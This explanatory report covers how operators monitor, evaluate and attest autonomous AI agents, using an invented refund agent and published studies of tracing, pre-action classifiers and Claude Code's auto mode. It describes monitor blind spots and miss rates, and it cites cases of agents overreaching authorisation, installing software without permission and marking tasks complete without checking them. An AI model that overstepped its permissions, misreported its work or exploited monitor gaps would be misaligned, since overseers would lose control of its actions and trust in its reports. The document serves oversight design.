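# Monitoring, evaluating and attesting the actions of autonomous AI agents

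## What monitoring, evaluation and attestation each do

Monitoring, evaluation and attestation are three ways of overseeing AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks for someone with little step-by-step instruction. Monitoring means watching an agent's actions during or soon after a run to detect or stop harmful ones. Evaluation means scoring the agent's decisions or results against a stated standard. Attestation means producing a statement, signed by an identified party, that a third party can check. The same software can often do all three jobs, so it is easy to miss that a tool that does one well may do nothing for the other two.

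### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using software tools. Most current agents are built around a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop: the model plans a step, acts through one of its tools, observes the result and repeats. Surrounding software, which the framework calls the harness, turns the model's output into real actions and feeds the results back as input. The framework's definition of an agent excludes systems without this loop, such as a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

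*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency if its instructions specify less about how to behave, if it pursues goals to a greater extent, if it affects the world more directly and if it can work over longer periods. For oversight, the degree of agency probably matters more than whether a system is called an agent. A system that pays refunds has more agency than one that drafts them for a clerk to approve, even if both contain the same model.

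A tool call is one request by an agent to outside software, such as a payment, a file change or a web request. The trajectory, sometimes called a trace or transcript, is the full sequence of the agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results on one task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the outside world when the agent has finished. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its trajectory by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

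### One refund and three questions

In an invented example, a retailer runs a refund agent and is responsible for what it does, which makes the retailer its operator. The agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day. Of these, 1,000 are refund decisions, and the rest look up orders, read policies and write to customers. The agent may pay up to $500 per refund without approval, so it could pay out up to $500,000 a day without anyone approving it. The retailer accepts returns within 30 days, but the agent refunds $480 for an item returned on day 47.

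Companies use agents for roughly this kind of work. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found customer-facing agents in narrow, high-volume roles, such as using a handbook of procedures to resolve queries. These agents usually worked under strict limits.

Monitoring determines whether a particular action should go ahead. The invented retailer uses a pre-action check, a monitor that must approve a tool call before the agent's software carries it out. The $480 payment is below the $500 limit, so the check lets it pass, as designed. A threshold on the amount is an ordinary rule. For example, Chan, in a blog post also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, suggests flagging financial transactions above a set sum for the user to review.

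Evaluation assesses whether the decision was right. That night an automated judge, a language model that scores another system's decisions, checks the trajectory against the returns policy and marks the refund as wrong. The money has already gone, but the retailer learns that its agent misapplies the 30-day window and has a reason to look for other cases.

Attestation lets an outsider verify what happened. The retailer's system has written a receipt, a signed record of one action and of the decision that allowed or refused it. If a bank or a court trusts the signer and its clock, the receipt proves that the agent paid $480 at 14:03 under policy version 7. It does not show whether the agent should have paid, or whether the payment followed the rules, because "under policy version 7" only identifies the rules in force at the time.

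*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) also defines its functions by the question each one answers. The questions are whether the operator knows that the agent exists, what the agent provably is, whether it may take an action, what happened "in a form someone else can check", and what components the agent consists of. The list does not include whether a permitted action was a good one. A retailer that built only these five functions, with a policy that covered only the amount, would authorise the $480 refund, record it accurately and never learn that it was a mistake. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a vendor, Aurite AI, and state that their paper reports design reasoning and private pilots rather than measured results.

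The three functions differ in what they are meant to establish and when they run, and much less in the technology they use. If the pre-action check had received the return date, it could have compared 47 with 30 and blocked the payment. The automated judge would become a monitor if the same model, with the same instructions, ran before the payment and had the power to refuse it. An illustrative test in Anthropic's guide checks that a support agent handling a refund verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. Those checks belong to evaluation because they produce a score on a test case, but an operator could run most of them live.

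Not every check should run live, partly because a monitor has to decide at once. Chan and colleagues conclude that real-time monitoring best suits violations of clear rules, such as forbidden tools, usage caps and leaks of sensitive information. Some facts also emerge too late for a live monitor. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that hires staff over a long period, whose bias might show only across many hires. The invented retailer cannot know an item's condition until the warehouse opens the box. Live checks can also cause delays and break down. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that their check sits in the path of every request, and that when it fails, the agent's legitimate actions fail too.

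Evaluation can also happen before an agent is deployed, which is the use Anthropic's guide concentrates on, so "monitor during, evaluate after" is only a rough rule. Evaluation can also examine the agent's steps as well as the result. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the figures fell within tolerance and the output passed. The researchers found that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong" only when they reviewed the agent's steps. The refund agent could make the same kind of mistake by approving a valid return on day 12 without opening the policy, and a judge that sees only the outcome would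 score that as correct.

The verdict also depends on the standard. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The $480 refund is wrong under a 30-day policy. But if the item was faulty and the law gave the customer longer to return it, the judge needed a different standard, and its score reflects the retailer's policy more than the agent's performance.

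### Three senses of "attestation"

People use "attestation" for at least three different things, and a buyer should establish which one a vendor means.

The first kind of attestation is a signature on a record of a single event, as in the receipt for the $480 payment. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes "governance receipts" that tie each action to the exact policy that governed it. The agent signs first, and the service that enforces the policy then signs over the agent's signature, so verification fails if anyone later changes the action or the policy decision. The signatures show who vouched for the entry and whether anyone has altered it since, but a signer can sign a false entry.

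The second is a hardware-backed statement about which software ran. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a digital signature over measurements stored securely in hardware, which the requester validates. The measurements are in effect fingerprints of the software the machine loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the internet standards body IETF, describes an attester that produces evidence about itself, a verifier that appraises the evidence against a policy, and a relying party that uses the appraisal to decide whether to trust the attester. For instance, a bank's system might refuse to transact with a machine unless it has confirmed that the machine is in a good state. The invented retailer could use this to show that its server had loaded the approved versions of the refund agent and the pre-action check. That statement would have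 been true on the afternoon in question, because approved software made the mistake.

The third sense is the auditor's report. NIST's glossary also includes this sense, in an entry from an international standard that defines attestation as the issue of a statement that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements. Electropedia (2013), the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, has an earlier version in which the statement is based on a decision following review. It distinguishes first-party attestation, where an organisation vouches for itself, from third-party attestation, and notes that the assurance carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own. An audit firm might examine the retailer's refund controls over three months and state that they met a named standard. The firm could honestly state this even if the $480 payment was made during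 those months, provided its sample missed the payment or the standard tolerated some errors.

The senses of "attestation" are easy to confuse. Oswal and Cadeddu use the word both for the process that gives a running agent its credentials and for their signed ledger of decisions. Reid and colleagues define it broadly enough to cover any verifiable claim about an agent, a tool or a piece of content that another party can use without taking the issuer's word for it. *Proof of Execution* (2026) uses the term more precisely, distinguishing between statements about how software was built, hardware statements about the machine running it, and the paper's own records of an agent's live actions.

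Attestation can also come before an action. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which independent parties each confirm a precondition before the action. Each confirmation applies to only one action, so nobody can reuse it. In the retailer's case, the warehouse would sign a statement of the return date, which the pre-action check lacked, and the payment system would not pay without that statement.

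### Two earlier classifications

Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how, and they propose three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Their monitoring is close to monitoring as defined above. Their logs are material for evaluation and attestation but are neither, since a log contains no verdict, and an unsigned log held by the operator proves little to anyone else. They also point out that monitoring does not require logs. A messaging service can delete harmful messages as they pass and keep no copy, and some business customers want this for confidentiality. However, a retailer that monitored without keeping records could block a bad refund but would have nothing to evaluate that night and nothing to show a court.

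Agent identifiers do not correspond to monitoring, evaluation or attestation. An identifier shows the other party to a transaction that an agent is involved, and may show which one. It can also carry an "agent card" that lists the agent's permissions, its user and developer, and the results of past evaluations. Evaluation enters their scheme mainly through this card. With an identifier, the refund agent's payment provider would know that software rather than a clerk had sent the $480, and whom to contact about it. Reid and colleagues cover related questions more fully in their four-part division of attribution (whose agent caused this?), authorisation (who gave it the mandate?), oversight and evaluation. Monitoring, evaluation and attestation all presuppose answers to those two questions.

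Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering before a run, real-time monitoring during it and post-hoc auditing afterwards. Their category of auditing covers both reconstructing what the agent did and judging whether it did the work properly. The division into monitoring, evaluation and attestation leaves out steering, which includes configuration, such as spending budgets, restricted data access and mandatory approvals, and guidance, such as supplying context or revising the agent's plan with it. The refund agent's $500 limit is an example of steering, which the monitor enforces. A lower limit would have sent the $480 payment to a person regardless of what date information the monitor had.

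They add four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must know what the system can and cannot do, observe enough of its actions, have meaningful control over its behaviour, and intervene in time when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three. A stop button is little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it, and full records do not guarantee that they can. In a test that Passi and Singh cite, the five cooperating agents that make up Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A person checking their work would have had to read 7,230 words. The laboratory cases come from fieldwork with one computational biology team, so they show in detail how oversight breaks down but not how often. Still, the four conditions apply to any control that ultimately relies on a person, and a retailer could satisfy every definition of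 monitoring without meeting any of them.

Passi and Singh's scheme has no signed records and relies on contracts to give outsiders evidence. They advise organisations that adopt agents to insist beforehand on access to the logs relevant to an incident, independent assessment and clear rules for retaining data. Audit rights and signatures complement each other, because a right of access is worth little if the vendor has quietly edited the log. A signature would expose such edits but doesn't entitle anyone to see the log. Neither can supply information that was never logged, such as the return date.

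## Recording what an agent does

Monitoring, evaluation and attestation all use the same record of an agent's run, and none of them can recover a fact that nobody recorded at the time. Operators therefore need to design the record before choosing monitors, judges or signing tools.

### What to capture

An entry for a consequential action should record the agent and model version, the person or organisation the agent acts for, the instruction, the tool call and its arguments, the result, the policy version, any approval and the time. The table below shows such an entry for the $480 refund in the invented example. The last column lists what the retailer could not establish without each field.

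| Field | Invented entry | What the retailer could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 18 September 2026; requested 14:03:07, completed 14:03:09 | Which rules were in force, and whether the approval came before the payment |
| Agent | Refund agent, version 3.2 | Which other refunds came from the same version |
| Model | Name of the model requested and of the model that answered | Whether a change of model caused the mistake |
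| Acting for | The returns department, at the request of customer C-2210 | Who gave the agent its authority |
| Instruction | The customer's message; standing instructions, version 12 | Whether the agent misread a sound instruction or followed a bad one |
| Tool call and arguments | Issue refund; order 88317; $480; original card | What the agent tried to do |
| Facts relied on | Bought 1 August, returned 17 September (day 47) | Whether the return fell within 30 days |
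| Policy | Version 7; rule applied: amount within the $500 limit | Which rule let the payment through |
| Approval | Automatic, by the pre-action check | Whether a person saw the payment first |
| Result | Accepted by the payment provider; reference P-5521; first attempt | Whether the money moved, and how many times |
| Place in the run | Trace and conversation identifiers; preceding step | Which steps led to the payment |

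The return date needs its own row because a payment system can send $480 when given only an order number and an amount. In the invented example, the agent had read the dates in an earlier tool call, so the judge could find them in the trajectory.

A missing field can disable one function without affecting the others. Without the return date, the receipt could still be verified and the $500 limit would still work, but nobody could judge the refund. A missing policy version causes a less obvious error. Suppose the retailer extends its returns window to 60 days in October and then re-scores September's refunds. A judge that cannot tell which policy applied in September would probably mark the $480 refund as correct.

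A record needs to name both the model requested and the model that answered, because they may differ. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, has a separate field for each. It also warns that the recorded provider may differ from the real one, since several companies offer models through the same interface.

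### Where to capture it

Software inside the agent's process can record the instruction, the reasoning text and each tool call the model requests. It cannot record what happens after a request leaves the process, and it misses any tool that has no recording code. OpenTelemetry notes that applications often run tools directly, and encourages developers to record these runs by hand where automatic methods don't record them. An agent that can change files on its machine may also be able to change a log kept there.

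A gateway is software that passes calls between the agent and its tools. It records the exact arguments of each call and is a natural place for the pre-action check. However, it records little about why the agent made a call, and it misses calls that take another route. If the refund agent could run its own programs and held the payment provider's key, it could pay a customer without going through the gateway.

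The system an agent acts on has the best evidence of the outcome. The payment provider knows whether $480 moved, but it may see only that the request came from the retailer's account, not which agent made it or what the customer had asked for.

Recording from one position is rarely enough, as retries show. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running agents, describes an agent that created 43 duplicate tickets overnight. The first request had succeeded, but the response timed out, so the agent kept trying. Red Hat argues that a trace would have exposed the loop within minutes. A trace would plausibly have shown the repetition, but from inside the agent a request with no response looks like a failure. The ticket system held the surest evidence that each attempt had worked.

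Some software also retries automatically and logs all the attempts as a single call, so one $480 refund in the log could correspond to several payments. Each attempt needs its own entry. The invented retailer should also send the payment provider an identifier for the refund so that it can later match its entries to the provider's. It is probably worth recording payments at all three positions, but recording order look-ups only in the agent's process may be enough.

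### Linking steps and sub-agents into one trace

OpenTelemetry divides a run into spans, each recording one timed operation and the operation that started it. The linked spans form a trace. For the invented refund, a span named `invoke_agent` would cover the agent's turn. It would have child spans for the calls to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call, including the order look-up and the payment. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for a conversation identifier that connects several turns. It also adds a separate span for a workflow that coordinates several agents.

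A sub-agent's work can easily go missing from a trace. Cloudflare's *Tracing*, the documentation for its agent tools, describes traces in which a sub-agent's work appears under the operation that invoked it. This works only if the request carries the trace identifiers. If the invented refund agent asked a sub-agent on another server whether the return was eligible, and that server never received the trace identifier, the main trace would contain only the question and the answer "eligible". The step in which the sub-agent misread the 30-day rule would be recorded in an unconnected trace or not at all. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, requires a conversation identifier on every span in a conversation and advises giving each agent in a workflow a unique name.

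The conventions are not yet stable. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model provider. In June 2026 the project moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they still had "Development" status there and no official release as of 21 August.

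Vendors are adopting OpenTelemetry. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that in October Anthropic began a public beta of a feature that exports OpenTelemetry traces to customers' existing tools. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that adding support for each new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time. It also describes a trial in which AI agents write much of the recording code and engineers review the plan and the result.

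An operator can use the conventions now but should store the version with each entry. OpenTelemetry told existing tools built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep their old field names by default, so two tools in one company may record the same fact under different names. A search for the new name would miss the older tool's entries without warning.

In the conventions published before the June move, the OpenTelemetry span for a tool call has no field for the policy version, the approval or the person the agent acts for. Cloudflare records approvals as separate spans. The invented retailer would have to add fields for the policy version and the person, and check that every tool in the chain preserves them.

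### What to redact and how long to keep it

OpenTelemetry's default settings may leave out the most important facts. It treats instructions, user messages and model outputs as sensitive, and its recording tools should omit them unless the operator opts in. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. A default trace of the invented refund could therefore show that a refund tool ran for two seconds at 14:03 without an error, but not the amount, order number or return date.

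Cloudflare documents two agent frameworks that work with its tracing, Think and Flue. By default, Think stores no messages or tool contents, while Flue stores all of them. A company that switched from one to the other without checking this setting could lose its evidence or start collecting its customers' personal data.

For production use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive or bulky content separately and referencing it in the trace. An engineer investigating slow payments could then read the trace without access to customers' messages. Separate storage also helps with sampling, the common practice of keeping only some traces to save money, because OpenTelemetry allows content to be uploaded even if its trace isn't kept. Sampling may be acceptable for measuring speed, but the retailer needs an entry for every refund.

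Passwords and access keys are a particular danger because agents copy them. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 sessions in which a developer at Intel worked with a coding agent. It found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 records, spread over 16 sessions. Of those records, 44 were the developer's prompts, 654 were the agent's messages and 628 were arguments to tools, so a filter on the developer's prompts would have missed nearly all of them. Most were loose pattern matches, but 208 were high-confidence matches to five distinct access tokens.

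Their prototype, also named Soei, redacts before it saves anything. It keeps only the fields on an approved list, replaces strings that resemble credentials and scrambles file paths. A search of the log found no credentials, but a pattern search cannot find a secret in an unfamiliar format. The prototype also stores no message, command or file content, and the same rule would remove the customer's request from the refund entry. The retailer's approved list would need to include the amount, order number, dates, policy version and an internal number in place of the customer's name. It would need to leave out the card number and payment key.

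How long to keep an entry depends on who still has to use it. The retailer needs the customer's messages at least until the judge has scored the refund and the time for disputes has passed. It could then delete the messages and keep the less sensitive fields for longer, subject to any legal minimum. Very short periods are risky because an entry may still be needed days later. In Khan and K S's data, 19 of the 45 sessions lasted more than 24 hours, and when one session reused a file from another, the median gap was 8.8 days. Storage needs were small at this scale, since more than five months of activity took up 76 megabytes in raw form and 15 in the prototype's log.

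### An agent's claim and the evidence for it

A record can be complete in every field and still mislead if it contains the agent's description of an action instead of the action itself. Khan and K S tried to measure how much such descriptions differ from the actions. They used every transcript from the agent mode of VS Code Copilot on the first author's workstation between April and October 2026. The transcripts contained 20,577 tool calls and 2,336 episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent changed code in 893 of the episodes.

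For each of those 893 episodes, the study used a set of rules to detect any check made after the agent's last successful edit, such as compiling the code, running a test, running the changed program or opening the page in a browser. Episodes with no such check counted as unverified. The first version of the rules classified 42.1% of episodes as unverified. The first author then read samples of 30 episodes and found that the rules had missed real checks, including short throwaway test scripts. After three revisions to the rules, the figure was 25.1%.

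The final audit confirmed 25 of 30 "unverified" labels and 29 of 30 "verified" ones. Khan and K S used these rates to correct the estimate. Of the 25.1% labelled unverified, 83.3% were probably right, which gives 20.9 percentage points. Of the 74.9% labelled verified, about 3.3% were probably wrong, which adds 2.5 points. The corrected estimate is 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%.

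The pilot covered one developer and one product, and one of the authors did the auditing, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. The figure also measures checking rather than correctness. The developer may have tested some of the "unverified" code by hand outside the agent, and some "verified" episodes may have ended with a failed test, because the prototype detected that a check had run but not whether it passed. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is. Khan and K S cite AgentLens, a benchmark study of a different agent, in which 10.7% of successful runs showed missing verification, blind retries or repeated breakage.

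The agent's own to-do list was even less reliable. Of 322 items that it marked complete after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark. A dashboard that displayed those marks would present the agent's claims as finished work. The hypothetical refund agent could likewise write "checked the returns policy and issued the refund" in the customer's file without checking the policy. If the retailer kept that sentence but discarded the tool calls, the judge could not tell whether the agent had opened the policy.

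Even a record of tool calls can overstate what happened if the software writes the entry when the agent makes the request. In the study, 40 of 3,548 requested edits (1.1%) never succeeded. For illustration, if refund payments failed at the same rate, the retailer's log would show 11 payments in every 1,000 that the customer never received. Soei marks each request as "proposed" and changes the status only when a matching result arrives.

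Khan and K S argue that as people stop reviewing each step, the record has to answer four questions about any change an agent makes:

- **Accountability:** which agent, session and model produced this version, and on whose instruction? Timing is a poor guide. The study found 24 pairs of sessions in which one used files that the other had written, and a rule that linked sessions starting within ten minutes of each other's end found only six of them.
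- **Assurance:** what independent evidence shows that the change works, and is that evidence newer than the change? For the refund, the provider's confirmation shows that the money moved, while the return date is what the judge needs to assess the decision.
- **Auditability:** can the operator show that the record is complete and unaltered, and replay the context of the decision?
- **Containment:** did sensitive data enter the record or leave the machine?

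The questions suit code changes, but none directly covers whether the agent had permission to act. Records of payments therefore also need to include the policy version and the approval.

Completeness is the hardest part to establish from the log alone. A retailer whose agent issues refunds could compare the agent's log each night with the payment provider's list. If the provider listed 640 refunds made with the agent's credentials and the log contained 637, three refunds would be missing from the log. A tamper-evident log would not reveal them, because nobody had changed an entry.

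## Monitoring actions as the agent runs

Comparing the agent's log with the payment provider's list each night can reveal a refund missing from the log only after the money has gone. A monitor that checks actions as the agent runs can act sooner. How well it works depends mostly on what information it receives and how often it is wrong.

### Fixed rules, trained classifiers and language models

A fixed rule compares parts of a tool call with a list or a threshold, as the invented retailer's $500 limit does. It needs no model, so it adds almost no delay or running cost, and it gives the same answer every time. The main expense is the staff time to write and maintain it. A rule can use only the facts the operator supplies, which is why the retailer's check missed the late return.

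*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes rules in use on a platform where coding agents help scientists run computations. An agent may edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change to its own configuration could alter its permissions. It must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. None of these rules requires judging what the agent is trying to achieve.

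A rule like this matters only when an agent attempts something forbidden, which may be rare. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that, in a test of four coding agents, a fixed gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, all by the same agent. With no gate and a neutral instruction file, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The figures suggest that most of the agents' work didn't involve anything forbidden, but they don't show how much the gate helped, because steps and runs are different units.

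A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". It is usually much smaller than the agent's own model, so it tends to run quickly and use little compute, and it can recognise wordings that no written rule covers. It typically receives the request and the proposed tool call, and sometimes the recent history. It can make serious errors on text that differs from its training examples.

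*Parallax* (2026) tests a system that contains fixed rules, a trained classifier and a language model. Its strictest setting blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier, which was trained to spot malicious text, caused 14 of those errors by labelling ordinary emails, file changes and web requests as attacks with full confidence. The language model caused the other 4, and the fixed rules caused none. The default setting sends the troublesome types of action to the language model instead, and it blocked none of the 50. However, with such a small sample, its actual false positive rate could still be about 6%.

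A language model that reads the trajectory can compare an action with what the user asked for, but it is the slowest and most expensive kind of monitor. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model and measured a median of 3.3 seconds per approval, with the slowest 5% taking 11.4 seconds or more, at a cost of $0.017 per coding task. If checking a refund decision cost the same, the invented retailer would pay about $17 a day to check its 1,000 decisions, and few customers would notice a three-second wait. A coding agent that needed approval for 300 commands would spend more than 15 minutes waiting.

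Even a capable model cannot judge facts it never receives. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, a command that normally deletes old build files and then rebuilds a program. In a project whose settings define "clean" differently, the same command deletes the source code and its history. An approver that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks of this type, each paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command. When a language model read the full dialogue before approving commands, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. The researchers then ran each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gave the same model a report of what had changed. With this report, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 1.0% of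 the harmless ones. The researchers used their own benchmark, which doesn't include an attacker who adapts to the defence, but the difference in false blocks is too large to be sampling error.

A trial run works for commands that affect only one machine, because the system can restore the machine's earlier state. The retailer can't do a trial run of a payment, but it can give its pre-action check the missing dates, and a fixed rule is then enough.

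### Before the action or after the session

A pre-action check can prevent harm, but it delays every action and sometimes blocks a legitimate one. A review after the session causes no delay and can use the whole trajectory, including the results of each tool call, but it can only help people repair the damage from a harmful action sooner.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent took the word "continue" as permission to install software. Its user noticed and stopped it after 12 minutes. About 18 hours after the incident began, a separate oversight agent found the unauthorised package in a routine review and removed it. A later forensic review also found 107 unauthorised directories of agent skills and a damaged registry that no longer listed 17 of the original skills. The oversight agent had therefore detected the incident but missed most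 of its effects. This is only one case, but it shows why an alert from an after-the-fact review should prompt further investigation.

The choice can differ for each type of tool call. The invented retailer has good reason to check payments in advance, because recovering money from a customer is slow and unpleasant. It could review order look-ups each night instead, since a mistaken look-up usually does little harm.

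### One action or a sequence of actions

Most pre-action checks consider one tool call at a time, but some harm arises only from several calls together. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks exposed failures that existing tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access. The company concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. It added monitoring of whole trajectories and other safeguards before restoring limited access.

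Suppose the refund agent in the invented example pays $480 for the same order four times in a week. Each payment is below the $500 limit, so a check on single actions lets all four through. A rule that kept a running total for each order would stop the second payment, because the total would exceed the price of the item. A simple rule can check a sequence of actions when the operator knows what pattern to look for. A language model is more useful for patterns that nobody has foreseen.

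Checking a sequence of actions takes more compute as the run goes on, because a language model has to process a transcript that grows with every step. The pattern the check is looking for may also become clear only at the last step, after the earlier ones have taken effect. An operator can limit both problems by running the check at intervals and again before any action that is hard to reverse.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

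Auto mode is a pre-action check in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Unusually, it has both published error rates and independent tests. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company feared that many had stopped reading them. Auto mode makes most of these decisions for the user. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan as of 12 November 2026.

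Auto mode first applies fixed rules. Tools that only read or search can run without further checks. Edits to files inside the project folder can too, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. All other actions, including shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests and calls to outside services, go to a language model that Anthropic calls the transcript classifier. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode ignores any broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs.

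The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". Most actions pass this stage. If an action is flagged, the model receives the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the system can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

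The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, such as destroying data, disabling logs or changing shared systems without review. It also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages, because a persuasive explanation could lead the classifier to approve a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest bad actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

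This design withholds information that the classifier sometimes needs. If an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. A refund monitor built the same way would receive the customer's message, the order number and the amount, but not the purchase date that the agent had read in the order system, so it would probably be poor at enforcing a 30-day rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to give the classifier selected facts from a trusted source. The classifier now receives information about whether the destination is public or private before the agent publishes code, and about what unsaved changes exist before the agent runs a command that could discard them.

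When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the system stops the agent and hands the decision to the user. A false positive therefore usually leads to one more attempt rather than ending the task.

Sub-agents need extra checks. A sub-agent treats the main agent's instruction as its user's request, so a task the real user never wanted would look fully authorised within the sub-agent's context. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it. It reviews the sub-agent's actions again when the results come back, and attaches a warning if it finds a problem.

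### What the published error rates mean

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False positive rate on real calls | False negative rate on real overreaching actions | False negative rate on artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
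| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more bad actions through. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user may have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change but not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

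The 17% figure is much less certain than the 0.4%. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

The share of the monitor's flags that will be right depends on how common bad actions are, as well as on these two rates. Suppose 20 of the invented refund agent's 10,000 daily tool calls are bad, and its monitor has the same error rates as auto mode.

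| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Bad calls caught | 20 × 0.934 = 18.7 | 20 × 0.83 = 16.6 |
| Acceptable calls wrongly flagged | 9,980 × 0.085 = 848.3 | 9,980 × 0.004 = 39.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18.7 of 867.0, or about 2% | 16.6 of 56.5, or about 29% |

With both stages, the monitor catches about 17 bad calls a day and wrongly flags about 40 acceptable ones. The first stage alone would catch two more bad calls a day but raise about 800 more false alarms. In auto mode, a false alarm makes the agent try again, but if a person has to read every flag, they may be able to read 57 a day properly but not 867.

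This result is only illustrative, because the false positive and false negative rates come from different datasets. It also depends heavily on the assumed number of bad calls. About 4% of the flags from both stages would be right if 2 of the 10,000 calls were bad, and about 81% if 200 were. A good monitor may therefore raise mostly false flags when the agent rarely misbehaves, so an operator needs an estimate of how often the agent misbehaves to judge the monitor.

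### The comparison with human reviewers

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default on several plans, it published a comparison of auto mode with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command that would never run.

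The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

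This is good evidence that routine approval by people is a weak control, though it has limits. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about borderline cases. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. Most importantly, the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's 0.4% false positive rate makes it implausible that it scored well by blocking nearly everything, but that rate comes from an earlier test on a different dataset.

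The experiment also measured people approving requests in the middle of other work. A specialist examining one unusual payment with the order history open would probably do much better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

The company's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have differed in their work or experience.

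Two outside firms also tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never had access to, so the improvement is more likely to extend to new cases.

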